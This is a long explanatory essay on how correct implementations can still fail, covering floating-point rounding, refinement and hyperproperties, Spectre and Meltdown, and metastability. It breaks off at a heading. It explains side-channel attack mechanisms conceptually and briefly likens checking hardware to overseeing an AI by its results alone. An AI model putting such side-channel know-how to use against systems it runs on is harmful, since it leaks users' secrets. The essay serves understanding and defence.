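Specialists often reply to such stories that the arithmetic did what its specification said. IEEE (2019), describing the current standard, states that results are "uniquely determined" by the inputs, the sequence of operations and the formats of the results. The unexpected results of 0.1 + 0.2 and 10¹⁶ + 1 are therefore not malfunctions, unlike the Pentium division bug of 1994, in which the hardware returned wrong quotients. The mistake is to expect floating-point numbers to follow the rules of real arithmetic, in which the order of addition never matters. Goldberg (1991), in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, found it surprising that many people considered the subject esoteric when almost every programming language and computer relied on it.

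This is a good defence of the arithmetic, including in Rump's example, but it is weaker for Monniaux's examples. According to the IEEE description, the user controls the inputs, sequence of operations and formats, but someone who writes an ordinary C program leaves much of that to the compiler. The original standard applied to the whole environment the user sees, including the software, so a processor could follow the rules while the system as a whole did not. The defence also offers little help to someone who has only the final number, because 1.1726 looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

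### What helps

The oldest remedy is error analysis, in which a mathematician or programmer works out beforehand how large rounding errors can get. In a sum of n numbers, each number goes through at most n − 1 additions, so the total error is at most about (n − 1) × u times the sum of the numbers' absolute values. For 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶, with u about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, this limit is about 2 × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁶, or 4.4. An answer of 0 or 1 is worthless if it could be off by 4.4, and the programmer can find this out without knowing the right answer.

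Few programmers do this. Kahan observed in *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation?* that skill in error analysis had declined as the number of programmers grew. Kahan, who played a leading part in creating IEEE 754, wanted better diagnostic tools in hardware and programming languages but warned that no automatic scheme was foolproof.

Interval arithmetic automates part of the analysis by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. It rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true answer always lies between them. Boldo and colleagues say this roughly doubles the running time. For Rump's expression on the IBM mainframe, the resulting interval would have been too wide to be useful as an answer, but its enormous width would have clearly warned users that the ordinary floating-point result was unreliable.

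The warning can also be a false alarm. If x lies between 1 and 2, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it ignores the fact that both are the same x. Rump stresses that swapping intervals into an existing program is likely to fail, and that the method works when mathematicians design the algorithm around it. Monniaux points to a related success with Astrée, a program that checks other programs while allowing for rounding errors, and which has proved properties of aircraft flight-control software.

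Reproducible summation gives the same total regardless of the order in which numbers are added. One method keeps a running total in a 4,288-bit register, wide enough to add products of any two doubles exactly, and rounds only at the end, so the result is also accurate. A less demanding method keeps only the most significant part of the total, in pieces that line up the same way on every core. The total then does not depend on the number of cores, but it can still be inaccurate if the numbers mostly cancel out.

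IEEE 754 only recommends correct rounding for functions such as sine and logarithm, so they need a separate remedy. Monniaux found that the sine of 14,885,392,687 differed by more than 11% between two systems. Correct rounding is hard for these functions because the exact value can lie extremely close to the point where rounding changes direction. For some inputs, a library has to compute a logarithm to about 117 bits to round it correctly to 53.

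The open-source CORE-MATH project has made this practical. It aims to make correctly rounded functions fast enough for the standard libraries to adopt (CORE-MATH talk, 2023), and the libraries have been adopting them. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* (Zimmermann, 2025) counted 31 correctly rounded single-precision functions in the GNU C library, which most Linux systems use. By February 2026, at least one library rounded correctly in double precision for every one-variable function in the 1999 C standard except atan, cosh, sinh and tanh, according to an update of the paper (Zimmermann, 2026). The GNU library added correctly rounded versions of cosh, sinh and tanh in July (Openwall release announcement, 2026).

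Correct rounding now makes functions only a little slower, and sometimes no slower at all. The correctly rounded single-precision cosine that Zanella (2026) proposed for the GNU library in *math* took 20% longer than the old one when compiled for the most basic 64-bit PCs, but 8% less time when compiled for somewhat newer ones. Intel's library lets programmers choose between an ordinary logarithm and a correctly rounded one, as Zimmermann (2026) noted in the August *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* update.

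The standard is also under revision. The current version expires in 2029, and work on its successor began in 2025, according to the *CFP Study Group report* from WG14, the C language committee. Developers were already discussing in 2022 whether the new version should require correct rounding of these functions, and the revision group is still debating rounding (WG14, 2026).

IEEE's *currently active working groups and projects* lists a separate effort on number formats for machine learning, where 16 bits or fewer per number are common. Boldo and colleagues warned in 2023 that the variety of new formats could bring back the confusion of the years before 1985. Manufacturers had documented the arithmetic of their machine-learning hardware so poorly that researchers had to feed it specially chosen numbers to work out how it rounded.

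## What a correct implementation can still get wrong

Floating-point arithmetic mostly surprises people who have misread its rules, but a side channel can leak a secret even when the implementation follows every rule. This is possible because of what "meeting a specification" means mathematically.

### Runs and refinement

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) treats a system as the set of all the runs it could produce. A run, or trace, is the sequence of states the system passes through in one execution. A trace property is a condition that each run meets or fails on its own, such as "the system never writes to the network after reading a file". It can also be treated as the set of all runs that meet the condition, and a system satisfies the property if all its runs are in that set.

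A specification is a set of runs too, and usually a generous one, because a good specification leaves choices open. Parnas regretted fixing the order of the rotations in his module for just this reason. An implementation refines the specification if the specification allows everything the implementation can do. In other words, the runs of the implementation (I) are a subset of the runs that the specification allows (S). If every run in S has some trace property P, then so does every run in I:

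I ⊆ S and S ⊆ P,
so I ⊆ P.

*seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues) describes a small operating system kernel whose C code refines a much simpler specification. Proving this refinement took about 25 person-years. Engineers could then prove a trace property of the specification and know that the C code had it too, which saves a great deal of work.

### Properties of the whole system

Some requirements make no sense for a single run. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for a requirement on a system's whole set of runs. Formally, a hyperproperty is the set of systems that a policy allows. Any trace property (a requirement on individual runs) can be restated as a hyperproperty, but many hyperproperties can't be checked one run at a time.

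One example is noninterference, a form of secrecy in which commands from users with a high security clearance must have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. A run is acceptable only if the system has another run, without those commands, that looks the same to the low-clearance users.

A refinement can also break a limit on mean response time across all runs. Suppose a service has 99 possible runs that each answer one request in half a second, and one run that takes 20 seconds. The mean is about 0.7 seconds, which meets a one-second limit because the fast runs offset the slow one. An implementation that always took 20 seconds would still be a refinement, since its only run is one of the original hundred, but it would miss the limit by 19 seconds.

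Hyperproperties also turn up in problems that don't involve secrecy. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives the example of codes for sending data over a noisy channel. Any two code words must differ in some minimum number of places, so that noise is unlikely to turn one into the other, and this requirement can't be checked by looking at a single code word.

### The refinement paradox

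Clarkson and Schneider use a system that holds one secret bit to show how refinement can destroy secrecy. Its specification allows it to output 0, 1 or the secret bit, so the possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. The table compares the specification with two systems that refine it.

| Secret bit | Outputs the specification allows | System that always outputs 0 | System that always outputs the secret |
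|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both systems are correct because neither does anything the specification forbids. But the system that always outputs the secret reveals it every time. The specification protected the secret by allowing runs in which the output differs from it, and this refinement removes those runs.

The specification was arguably already poor, because its policy covers only which outputs are possible, not how likely they are. If a system picked among the three options at random with equal probability, its output would match the secret two times out of three, so an observer would learn something. Clarkson and Schneider point out, however, that such policies are useful when the exact probabilities are unknown.

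Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* calls the same problem the "Refinement Paradox". Ordinary refinement lets a programmer implement "choose any value for v" as "set v to 5", or to anything else of the right type, including a hidden value. Morgan solves this with a stricter kind of refinement, which also requires that an observer learn no more from the implementation than from the specification.

The problem also arises in realistic software. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) considers an operating system in which program A may send messages to program B, but B may not send anything to A. Each program has a queue for incoming messages. In one version of the system, A gets an error code when B's queue is full. The code is helpful, but B controls how quickly it empties its queue, so B can use the code to pass information to A. In the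 secure version, the system silently discards the message instead. Both versions refine the same specification if the proof compares only the contents of the queues.

Another flaw in the insecure version is that it adds 1 to a counter of attempted messages before checking whether the sender has permission, then subtracts 1 if the sender doesn't. This restores the counter's original value, so the flaw doesn't show up in a proof that compares only the states before and after the call. But the intended receiver may be running on another processor core, where it can read the counter before it is restored. Sun and colleagues adapted the example from ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems, and found that two leaks known from the standard's single-core version were also present in the multicore version.

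### When refinement is safe

Refinement does preserve many hyperproperties, and Clarkson and Schneider proved that these include every safety hyperproperty. A hyperproperty is a safety hyperproperty if every violation shows up in a finite set of partial runs and can't be undone by anything that happens later or in other runs. If an implementation contained such a set, its specification would contain it too, and so would also violate the hyperproperty. More generally, refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that still hold when any runs are removed from a system that satisfies them.

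*Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) gives a way to recognise many of the safe cases. Refinement preserves a requirement that uses only "for all runs", such as "any two runs with the same public input have the same public output". It generally doesn't preserve a requirement that also uses "there exists a run", because it may remove that run. Noninterference for systems that make unpredictable choices is often a requirement of this second kind.

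One way to protect a secret is to choose a stricter definition of secrecy. Observational determinism requires that if two runs look the same to a low-clearance user at the start, they continue to look the same. It is a safety hyperproperty, so refinement preserves it. It would also have ruled out the specification with the secret bit from the outset, because an observer could see 0 in one run and 1 in another.

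To prove that seL4 keeps secrets, Murray and colleagues could no longer let its specification leave open any choice that users can see. In several places, the kernel made a visible choice using data that the specification didn't mention. Any of these could have been a leak, so they added detail to the specification until it determined each choice. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. They still considered it worthwhile, since they estimated that working from the specification had cut the effort roughly tenfold compared with reasoning about the C code directly.

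### Many hidden states behind one visible state

Even a well-chosen hyperproperty covers only what the specification describes. Lamport and Schneider describe a specification for a screen that displays characters and an implementation that draws them with pixels. Comparing the two requires a rule that translates pixels into characters. Anything proved about the characters carries over, but the rule treats two pixel patterns that show the same letter as identical. If a secret determines which pattern appears, the proof won't reveal the leak.

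Processors have the same structure. *Spectre is here to stay* (McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the visible state that the ISA defines, such as registers and memory, from the processor's hidden state, which includes its caches. A function R maps each hidden state m to the visible state s it represents, so R(m) = s. Many hidden states can map to the same visible state. If a processor had ten cache slots, each either empty or holding a copy of one particular number in memory, a single visible state could correspond to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hidden ones.

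McIlroy and colleagues call a processor correct if, whenever a program would take the ISA's visible state from s to s′, the processor can go from some hidden state that represents s to some hidden state that represents s′. The definition doesn't restrict which of the matching hidden states the processor ends up in, so the final hidden state can depend on a secret. They attribute side channels, including those that Spectre and Meltdown exploited, to this freedom. Their model is deterministic and doesn't describe any particular processor, which supports their claim that the problem is inherent in simulating one machine on another rather than a manufacturer's bug.

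Compilers have a similar gap. A programmer may overwrite an encryption key with zeros after using it, to remove it from memory. But if the program never reads that variable again, the compiler may delete the overwrite as unnecessary. D'Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, note that researchers have formally proved this optimisation correct, and that gcc applies it by default when optimisation is on. The program still computes the same results, but the key stays in memory. The paper attributes the gap to proofs that model the state of the program but not that of the underlying machine.

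People disagree about who is at fault in such cases. *Silent Bugs Matter*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues, reports that compiler developers expect programmers to follow the language specification strictly, while programmers may wrongly assume that their code is secure. Both positions are understandable, but the specification supports the developers, since it doesn't cover leftover copies of a key.

The seL4 proof has the same limit. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that secrets are safe only from leaks through channels that the model includes, and that timing is not one of them. One program might still learn about another by timing its own reads from a shared cache. Murray and colleagues also imagine someone moving the kernel to a processor with extra registers and forgetting to clear them when switching between programs. The proof might still succeed because the kernel never reads those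 registers, yet one program could leave a message there for another. The seL4 project has since completed the secrecy proof for 64-bit Arm processors, under the same assumptions.

One response is to write specifications that cover more. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* treats a specification as a condition on the program itself instead of on its runs. The condition can then cover memory use or low-level leaks, and refinement preserves all of it. Leakage contracts do something similar for processors by adding to the ISA a statement of what a program's execution may reveal. Both methods protect only the requirements that someone has written down.

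### What tests can show

Most tests check one run at a time. Suppose a tester tries the system that always outputs its secret. It outputs 0 when the secret is 0 and 1 when the secret is 1. Both outputs are allowed, so both tests pass.

Comparing the two runs may make a tester suspicious, but it doesn't prove a leak. A system that picked at random among the specification's three options would give the same pair of results four times out of nine. Many more runs would make random choice a very unlikely explanation, but they could never rule it out, because the missing output might appear in the next run.

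Tests are more informative for safety hyperproperties. Two runs with the same public input and different public outputs are enough to show that a system violates observational determinism. Other violations take more runs to expose. If a system splits a secret into ten shares and outputs one share per run, an observer may need ten runs to collect all ten. But passing any number of such tests doesn't prove that a system is secure, because the runs that would reveal a violation may be ones nobody has tried. To cover every pair of runs, engineers can treat two copies of the system as one larger system and prove an ordinary trace property of it.

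The same applies to someone who reviews an AI system's loan decisions one at a time. Each decision may look reasonable, but the reviewer can't tell whether the applicant's name affected it without knowing what the system would have decided for the same application under another name.

For some hyperproperties, no finite number of observed runs can show whether a system satisfies them. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) gives the example of a system that may start in a public or a secret state. The property requires every run to look, from outside, like some run that started in a public state. A run with no match so far may get one later, and even if every run so far has a match, the next may not.

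One solution is to give the monitor a description that covers every run that could start from a public state, and perhaps some that couldn't. If an observed run doesn't match the description, the monitor can report a violation at once. But writing the description takes knowledge of the system that the observed runs alone don't provide.

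## Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers published two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that could read secret data on computers whose processors were returning correct results. Both exploit the gap between a processor's hidden and visible states described in the previous section. In both, work that the processor started early and then discarded changes the hidden state.

### Why processors guess

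A program often has to look up a value in memory before it can decide what to do next. If the value isn't in the cache, it may take several hundred clock cycles (the processor's basic units of time) to arrive (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018, *Spectre Attacks*). Instead of waiting, the processor guesses which way the decision will go, mostly from how similar decisions went before, and continues from there, which is called speculative execution.

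The processor first saves a copy of its registers. When the value arrives, it checks the guess. If the guess was right, it keeps the results and saves a lot of time. If the guess was wrong, it restores the registers and takes the other path, losing about as much time as it would have by waiting.

Suppose, for illustration, that a program makes 1,000 decisions, each with a wait of 300 cycles followed by 300 cycles of work. A processor that always waits needs 600,000 cycles. A processor that guesses the outcome correctly 95% of the time does the work during the wait in 950 cases, so it needs 950 × 300 + 50 × 600 = 315,000 cycles and is nearly twice as fast. In the other 50 cases, it runs instructions that the program should never have reached.

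The wrong path isn't supposed to affect the program's results. The processor discards the values that the wrong path put in registers and keeps its results from reaching memory, but it doesn't restore the cache. If the wrong path read something from main memory, a copy can stay in the cache. The ISA doesn't require the processor to remove that copy, because it affects only the speed of later reads.

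In the notation of the previous section, suppose the processor is in hidden state m before a wrong guess and m′ after recovering from it. The registers and memory are the same in both states, so R(m) = R(m′), but the cache contents differ. If that difference depends on a secret, so does the speed of some later reads, and another program may be able to learn the secret by timing those reads.

### How the two attacks differ

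In a Spectre attack, a wrong guess by the processor causes a program to read data it should not read. For example, a program that looks up customer records may first check that each request is valid. The processor may guess that the check will succeed and start the lookup early. If the check then fails, the program continues as if the lookup had never happened, but the lookup may have left a trace in the cache that depends on the record's contents.

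The program in this example was allowed to read that part of memory, so the hardware did not block the read. The record's only protection was the program's own logic, which put the check before the lookup. In another form of the attack, known as Spectre v2, the processor wrongly predicts where in the program to continue and briefly runs the wrong code. Most of the later attacks in this section are versions of Spectre v2.

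Kocher and colleagues confirmed that Intel and AMD processors were vulnerable, as were Arm-based phone processors from Samsung and Qualcomm. They also wrote a program in JavaScript, the language web pages use to run code, that could read data belonging to the browser running it.

Meltdown breaks a hardware protection that is supposed to stop ordinary programs from reading the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. As *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains, operating systems typically placed the kernel's memory in every program's address space, the range of memory addresses the program can refer to. This made switching between the program and the kernel faster, and it was safe as long as the processor blocked any forbidden read.

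*Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues' journal article on the attack, explains that some processors could load a protected value into a temporary register before dealing with the access violation. In the meantime, later instructions could use the value. The processor then discarded those instructions' results and reported an error, as the ISA required, but the cache had already changed. Since the kernel usually has access to all physical memory, an attacker could read other users' data too.

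The original paper, *Meltdown* (2018), reported that the attack worked on Intel processors going back to at least 2010, whatever operating system they ran. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, adds that some IBM and Arm processors were vulnerable.

Meltdown was easier to fix in new hardware. A processor can withhold a protected value and still guess ahead everywhere else, as AMD's processors already did. Spectre is harder to fix because the processor guesses that the program's check will pass before it can determine that the check will fail. If it always waited for the result, it would lose much of the benefit of guessing.

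### Why correctness checks missed the problem

According to Kocher and colleagues, people had assumed that wrong guesses did not affect security, because processors undo their results. This was reasonable if a processor's job was to follow the ISA. It also fitted what researchers knew about side channels. They had been using timing to attack encryption software since 1996, and they knew that caches and the records processors use for guessing could leak information.

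McIlroy and colleagues point out that those earlier timing attacks observed only computations that a program was meant to perform. An engineer could therefore study an algorithm and its data, judge how much it might leak, and specially protect the encryption software. Spectre leaks information through computations that, according to the ISA, never took place. It can even reach data in memory that the program isn't using at the time.

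Someone reading the program's source code could easily miss this. The code looks safe because the check comes before the lookup.

Tests that compared only the processor's registers and memory with what the ISA requires would also have missed the leak, because these match after the processor recovers from a wrong guess. A proof of correctness would have succeeded for the same reason. To find the leak, a tester needed to compare runs with different secrets, as with other hyperproperties, and to count timing as something an attacker could observe.

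McIlroy and colleagues show in their model that a correct processor completely hides its caches from a program that cannot measure them. Giving the program a clock can be enough to break this abstraction. They also found that the leaks could affect processors regardless of the clock's resolution, so making the clock less precise is not an easy remedy.

McIlroy and colleagues add that "top minds" had overlooked these design flaws for decades. Kocher and colleagues called for new processor designs and for ISAs that specify what a processor may leak. Later work developed the idea of such specifications into leakage contracts. The case is a warning for anyone who supervises an AI system only by its final results. Work a system discards can still have effects, and checking correct results more carefully won't reveal them.

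### Chrome gives up on protection by language

Spectre was a particular problem for software that runs untrusted programs. Browsers do this constantly, because most web pages contain JavaScript. They relied partly on JavaScript's memory safety to keep one site's program from accessing another's data. A JavaScript program can't refer to memory outside the objects it has access to, and the software that runs it checks that each list lookup falls within the list.

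In principle, memory safety can isolate programs as effectively as hardware can. Some researchers had built operating systems in which all programs shared one address space and only the programming language kept them apart.

McIlroy and colleagues worked at Google, where they had helped develop Spectre defences for V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. They tested several defences and proved that one worked against the original form of Spectre, at least in their model. But they concluded that on 2019 hardware, speculative leaks "defeat all language-enforced confidentiality". A hostile program could read everything in its own address space, and they knew of no set of software defences that would stop every version of the attack.

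Chrome therefore switched to process isolation. A process is a running program with its own address space, and the browser now aims to keep different sites in different processes. A hostile page may still be able to read all the memory in its process, but the user's bank details should be in a different process.

This isn't a complete solution, since Spectre can also leak data between processes. But the operating system has more ways to protect that boundary. For example, it can clear the processor's records of past decisions when it switches processes, so that one program has less influence on the processor's predictions for the next.

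The conclusion about languages was also an engineering judgement about existing hardware, and a better combination of hardware and software might overturn it. *Triosecuris* (Baumann, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which the compiler adds checks that detect wrong guesses and replace sensitive values with harmless ones. The defence depends on a feature of some recent processors that restricts where a program can jump.

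Baumann and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that a protected program leaks no more when the processor guesses than the original program leaks when it doesn't. The proof covers three kinds of Spectre attack and applies to any program, not just to carefully written encryption software. But it uses simple languages and an idealised version of the hardware feature. They haven't yet added the defence to a real compiler, so they don't know how much it would slow programs down. The defence would not help a program that already leaked its secrets without guessing.

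### What the defences cost

Developers already had a defence against Meltdown, called KAISER, when the attack became public. Researchers had designed it to stop programs from locating the kernel in memory. It removes nearly all of the kernel from each program's address space, which leaves little for Meltdown to read. The drawback is that the processor has to switch memory maps each time a program calls the operating system, and again when the call returns.

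KAISER doesn't protect against Spectre, which needs several smaller defences. Developers add instructions that make a lookup harmless if the processor has guessed wrongly, or that stop the processor from guessing at risky points. Operating systems also clear some of the processor's hidden state when they switch between programs.

Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek (2022) made the most detailed measurements in *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*. They tested five Intel and three AMD processors from 2014 to 2021. On each one they ran Linux with its normal defences, then turned the defences off one by one to measure how much each slowed the system.

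| Type of work | Slowdown from Linux's and Firefox's normal defences |
|---|---|
| Frequent calls to the operating system | Over 30% on older Intel processors, under 3% on the newest |
| JavaScript in the Firefox browser | 15–25%, with little improvement over time |
| Heavy calculation in a single process | Usually within 0.5% of zero, and never more than 2% |
| The same operating-system test inside a virtual machine, with only the host's defences varied | Within 3% of zero, too small to separate from random variation |

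Defences slowed operating-system calls less on newer processors, mainly because those processors didn't need some of the slowest defences, including the one against Meltdown. The individual defences hadn't become dramatically faster. JavaScript stayed slow because it still needed defences against attacks that hardware designers hadn't fixed. About half the slowdown came from the checks Firefox added to huge numbers of list lookups to defend against the original form of Spectre.

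Much of the rest came from a defence against Speculative Store Bypass, a related attack that exploits a processor's guesses about recently written data. Linux 5.16, released in January 2022, stopped turning this defence on automatically for programs such as Firefox. The change should have made the browser faster, but it also increased the risk of attack.

The measured slowdown can be small even when complete protection would cause a large one, because Linux leaves some defences off. For example, many processors can run two programs on one core at the same time, and on some Intel models this lets one program pick up traces of the other's data. Turning the feature off would stop data leaking this way, but Linux leaves it on by default because turning it off would slow the machine considerably.

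*Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, a 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference talk on protecting virtual machines, made the same point more strongly. Complete protection would mean clearing several parts of the processor very often and pausing neighbouring cores, which the speakers considered too slow for realistic use.

Better software can recover some of the lost speed. Behrens and colleagues built an experimental kernel called Ward, which handles many requests without bringing other programs' data into its address space. It can then skip some of the slow defences, because there is less data to steal. On older processors, this removed as much as half of the slowdown the defences caused.

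Behrens was optimistic. The attacks that still slowed down new processors all dated from the first few months after the discovery of Spectre. For each new attack over the next three years, manufacturers had quickly fixed the hardware, or developers had found a way to block it in software with little loss of speed.

### New variants in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept finding new variants, and several of them get around defences already in use. In May 2025, Intel, AMD and Arm all published advisories that were partly about new attacks on processors. SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* describes one attack that researchers at ETH Zurich found in Intel processors. They said it brought back the full force of Spectre v2.

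Training Solo, another set of Spectre v2 attacks, became public the same month and mainly affected Intel processors. Intel responded by updating its microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor that manufacturers can change after sale, and Linux developers added defences to the kernel.

VMScape followed in September 2025. It threatens the separation between a virtual machine and the software that runs it, which cloud companies rely on when they rent virtual machines to customers who don't trust one another. The server manufacturer MiTAC Computing summarises AMD's bulletins on its *Security Center* page, which lists five generations of AMD processors, Zen 1 to Zen 5, as potentially affected when running the Linux virtualisation programs KVM and QEMU. AMD said it would help Linux developers and virtualisation companies introduce defences.

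Several more findings appeared in August 2026. On 6 August, AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) reported a possible weakness in Safe RET, a Linux defence against an earlier attack of the same family. An MIT researcher said an attack exploiting the weakness worked on Zen 1 and Zen 2 processors and might work on Zen 3 and Zen 4. AMD traced the problem to how Linux had implemented the defence. Linux included a fix by 9 August, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *快更新！AMD警告新漏洞18分钟读取密码文件* (2026).

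The work also affected Intel, whose newer processors have a built-in defence against Spectre v2 called eIBRS. Bada (2026) reported in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* that two MIT researchers had got around both AMD's and Intel's protections. According to Bada, AMD was fixing the problem, while Intel preferred to pay the researchers a bounty.

On 12 August, AMD (2026) published another bulletin, about a timing leak that affects all its Zen processors. AMD considered it a variant of known techniques and issued no new fix. It advised programmers to follow existing guidance, such as writing software whose running time doesn't depend on secret data. This leaves programmers to protect each program themselves, much as engineers did with encryption software before 2018.

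Processors that use RISC-V, an open ISA that any company can adopt, were vulnerable too. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reported on 13 August that researchers had demonstrated all the major kinds of Spectre attack on the SiFive P550 and on T-Head's Xuantie C910 and C920. Linux had adopted some fixes, and both manufacturers were working on the problem. Defences developed for Intel, AMD and Arm processors don't transfer directly, partly because RISC-V designs vary widely.

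On 29 September, the research group VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse, another version of Spectre v2. It affects just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into processor instructions as the program runs. *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) examined the compilers in the Linux kernel, Firefox and Oracle's GraalVM, which runs programs in Java and other languages. VUSec also demonstrated complete attacks on the Linux kernel. In *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, Kovacs (2026) lists processors from all three manufacturers as affected.

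This record suggests that Behrens's optimism was a little premature. It doesn't contradict his measurements, since a small software update may be enough to stop a new variant. But each update depends on someone finding the weakness first, and a processor that was safe from every known attack in 2022 may have been vulnerable to attacks discovered later.

### How serious is the threat?

McIlroy and colleagues estimated that leaks from speculative execution affected billions of processors, including essentially every fast one. The attacks can expose almost any data in memory, so protecting only passwords and encryption keys isn't enough.

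AMD's early reassurance about Spectre v2 didn't hold up well. In a statement reproduced in Guru3D's *amd rsponds on amd processor security status*, AMD said that differences in its designs meant a "near zero risk" from Spectre v2. It has since published repeated bulletins about the vulnerability, including *LFENCE/JMP Mitigation Update for CVE-2017-5715*, which warned that a defence AMD had recommended might not be strong enough.

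Linux has had more attention than most software, yet Baumann and colleagues note that attackers can still sometimes get past its defences. They blame programming mistakes, compromises between security and speed, and over-optimistic assumptions about what an attacker can do. Projects with fewer developers are probably worse off.

However, an attacker generally can't launch these attacks from elsewhere on the internet. Behrens's definition requires the attacker's program and the victim's to be on the same physical machine, and 凤凰网 says that the August attack on AMD processors requires the attacker to be running code there already. Baumann and colleagues note, though, that differences in timing can sometimes reveal hidden state even from a distance.

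How much protection this gives depends on what the machine does. People generally trust the applications they install on their own computers. If one turns out to be malicious, it can often read the owner's files directly, so Spectre adds little. Browsers and cloud servers, however, have to run untrusted code, so an attacker who can run a program on the machine may be the owner of a web page or an ordinary customer.

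There is little evidence that criminals use these attacks. In its bulletin on the weak defence, AMD said it knew of no active attacks using Spectre v2 against its products. This is somewhat reassuring, but AMD has an interest in the answer, and its statement covers only one kind of attack up to the date of the bulletin. Victims might also not notice an attack, since it can succeed without changing their programs' results.

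The lack of known cases may mean that the defences work, or that criminals have easier ways to steal data. Either way, different users can justify different priorities. Cloud and browser companies have good reason to pay for strong defences, because keeping strangers' programs apart is basic to what they offer. Most people with a personal computer can reasonably install the updates and worry more about ordinary malware.

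## How engineers make an interface hold

Most defences against Spectre block one leak at a time, and researchers keep finding more. Engineers have had more lasting success at the bottom of the stack, with the rule that every voltage counts as a 0 or a 1.

### From voltages to clean bits

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) begins with a circuit that doesn't follow this rule. The circuit represents the brightness of each point in a picture by a voltage, from 0 volts for black to 1 volt for white. Some parts copy the voltage, and others invert it, turning V into 1 − V. With an even number of inverting parts, the picture should come out unchanged, but it comes out slightly blurred. Each part adds a small error, so the picture gets worse as the chain gets longer. Later parts can't correct these errors, because 0.52 volts might be a corrupted 0.50 or a correct 0.52.

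A digital circuit uses only two values, so it can remove small errors. Engineers make the rules stricter for sending a bit than for receiving one. In one of the course's examples, a sender must produce at most 0.5 volts for a 0, but a receiver must treat anything up to 1 volt as a 0. For a 1, a sender must produce at least 3.5 volts, but a receiver must accept anything from 3 volts up. Engineers call these half-volt gaps noise margins.

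Suppose a circuit sends a 0 at 0.4 volts and interference adds 0.3. The next circuit receives 0.7 volts, which still counts as a 0. If that circuit is an inverter, it outputs a 1 of at least 3.5 volts and does not pass on the interference. A bit can pass through any number of such circuits without getting worse, whereas rounding errors can build up over a long floating-point sum.

The guarantee holds only if the output has had enough time to settle and the input is not between 1 and 3 volts, where the circuit may do anything. Interference of more than half a volt can also produce a wrong bit. But engineers know where interference comes from and can predict its size, so they can choose suitable margins.

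### Metastability

A signal passes through the forbidden middle range whenever it changes between 0 and 1, so designers make most circuits work in step with a clock. A flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, reads its input only when the clock ticks, by which time the input should have settled.

A signal from a keyboard, or from a part of the chip with a different clock, can change at any moment. If it changes just as a flip-flop reads it, the flip-flop's internal voltages can end up about halfway between 0 and 1, a condition called metastability. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares it to a golf ball stopped on top of a hump. The slightest disturbance will send it down one side or the other, but nobody can tell which. Electronic Design's *Clock Domain Crossing and Synchronizers (Part 1)* (2026) still describes the problem as unavoidable when signals cross between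 clocks.

The flip-flop settles eventually, because it contains two amplifiers that drive each other, and any small difference between their voltages grows exponentially. If it is metastable now, the chance that it will still be metastable after a time t is e^(−t/τ), where τ (tau) is a constant that depends on the circuit. Designers can't prevent metastability, so they wait before using the result and calculate how often the wait will be too short:

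Mean time between failures = e^(t/τ) / (T f₁ f₂)

T is the length of the window around each clock tick in which a changing input can cause metastability. The clock ticks f₁ times a second and the input changes f₂ times a second, so the flip-flop becomes metastable T f₁ f₂ times a second. A fraction e^(−t/τ) of these episodes last longer than the wait t. Multiplying this fraction by T f₁ f₂ gives the number of failures per second, and the formula is 1 divided by that number.

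As an example, let τ be 50 picoseconds (ps, trillionths of a second), T 100 ps, f₁ 1 GHz and f₂ 100 MHz. The flip-flop then becomes metastable 10 million times a second. If the circuit waits 1 nanosecond, e^(t/τ) is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the circuit fails about once every 49 seconds. If it waits 2 nanoseconds, e^(t/τ) is e⁴⁰, and the circuit fails about once every 750 years.

Engineers usually get this extra time with a synchroniser, in which a second flip-flop reads the first flip-flop's output one clock tick later. The second flip-flop's output is almost always a clean 0 or 1, though a change in the input may take one tick longer than expected to appear. TCP similarly accepts delay in exchange for reliability when it resends lost packets.

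The risk never reaches zero, and whether it is small enough depends on how many circuits there are. If a million devices each contained one circuit that failed every 750 years, one would fail about every six and a half hours. Waiting three nanoseconds instead of two would extend the time between failures across all the devices to about 360,000 years.

The failure rate also depends heavily on τ. If a low supply voltage doubled τ to 100 ps, the circuit that waits 2 nanoseconds would again fail every 49 seconds. Ginosar warns that low voltage and extreme temperatures can increase τ by several orders of magnitude. In one of his cases, a circuit with two flip-flops fails about once a minute, and the designer needs four to reach 1,000 years between failures.

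The formula doesn't protect against a badly designed synchroniser. Ginosar describes a spacecraft that passed a year of full tests without a fault before its power supply burned out. The designers had sent the same signal through two parallel synchronisers. One settled on 1 and the other on 0, and this contradiction switched on too many units at once.

### The Pentium division bug

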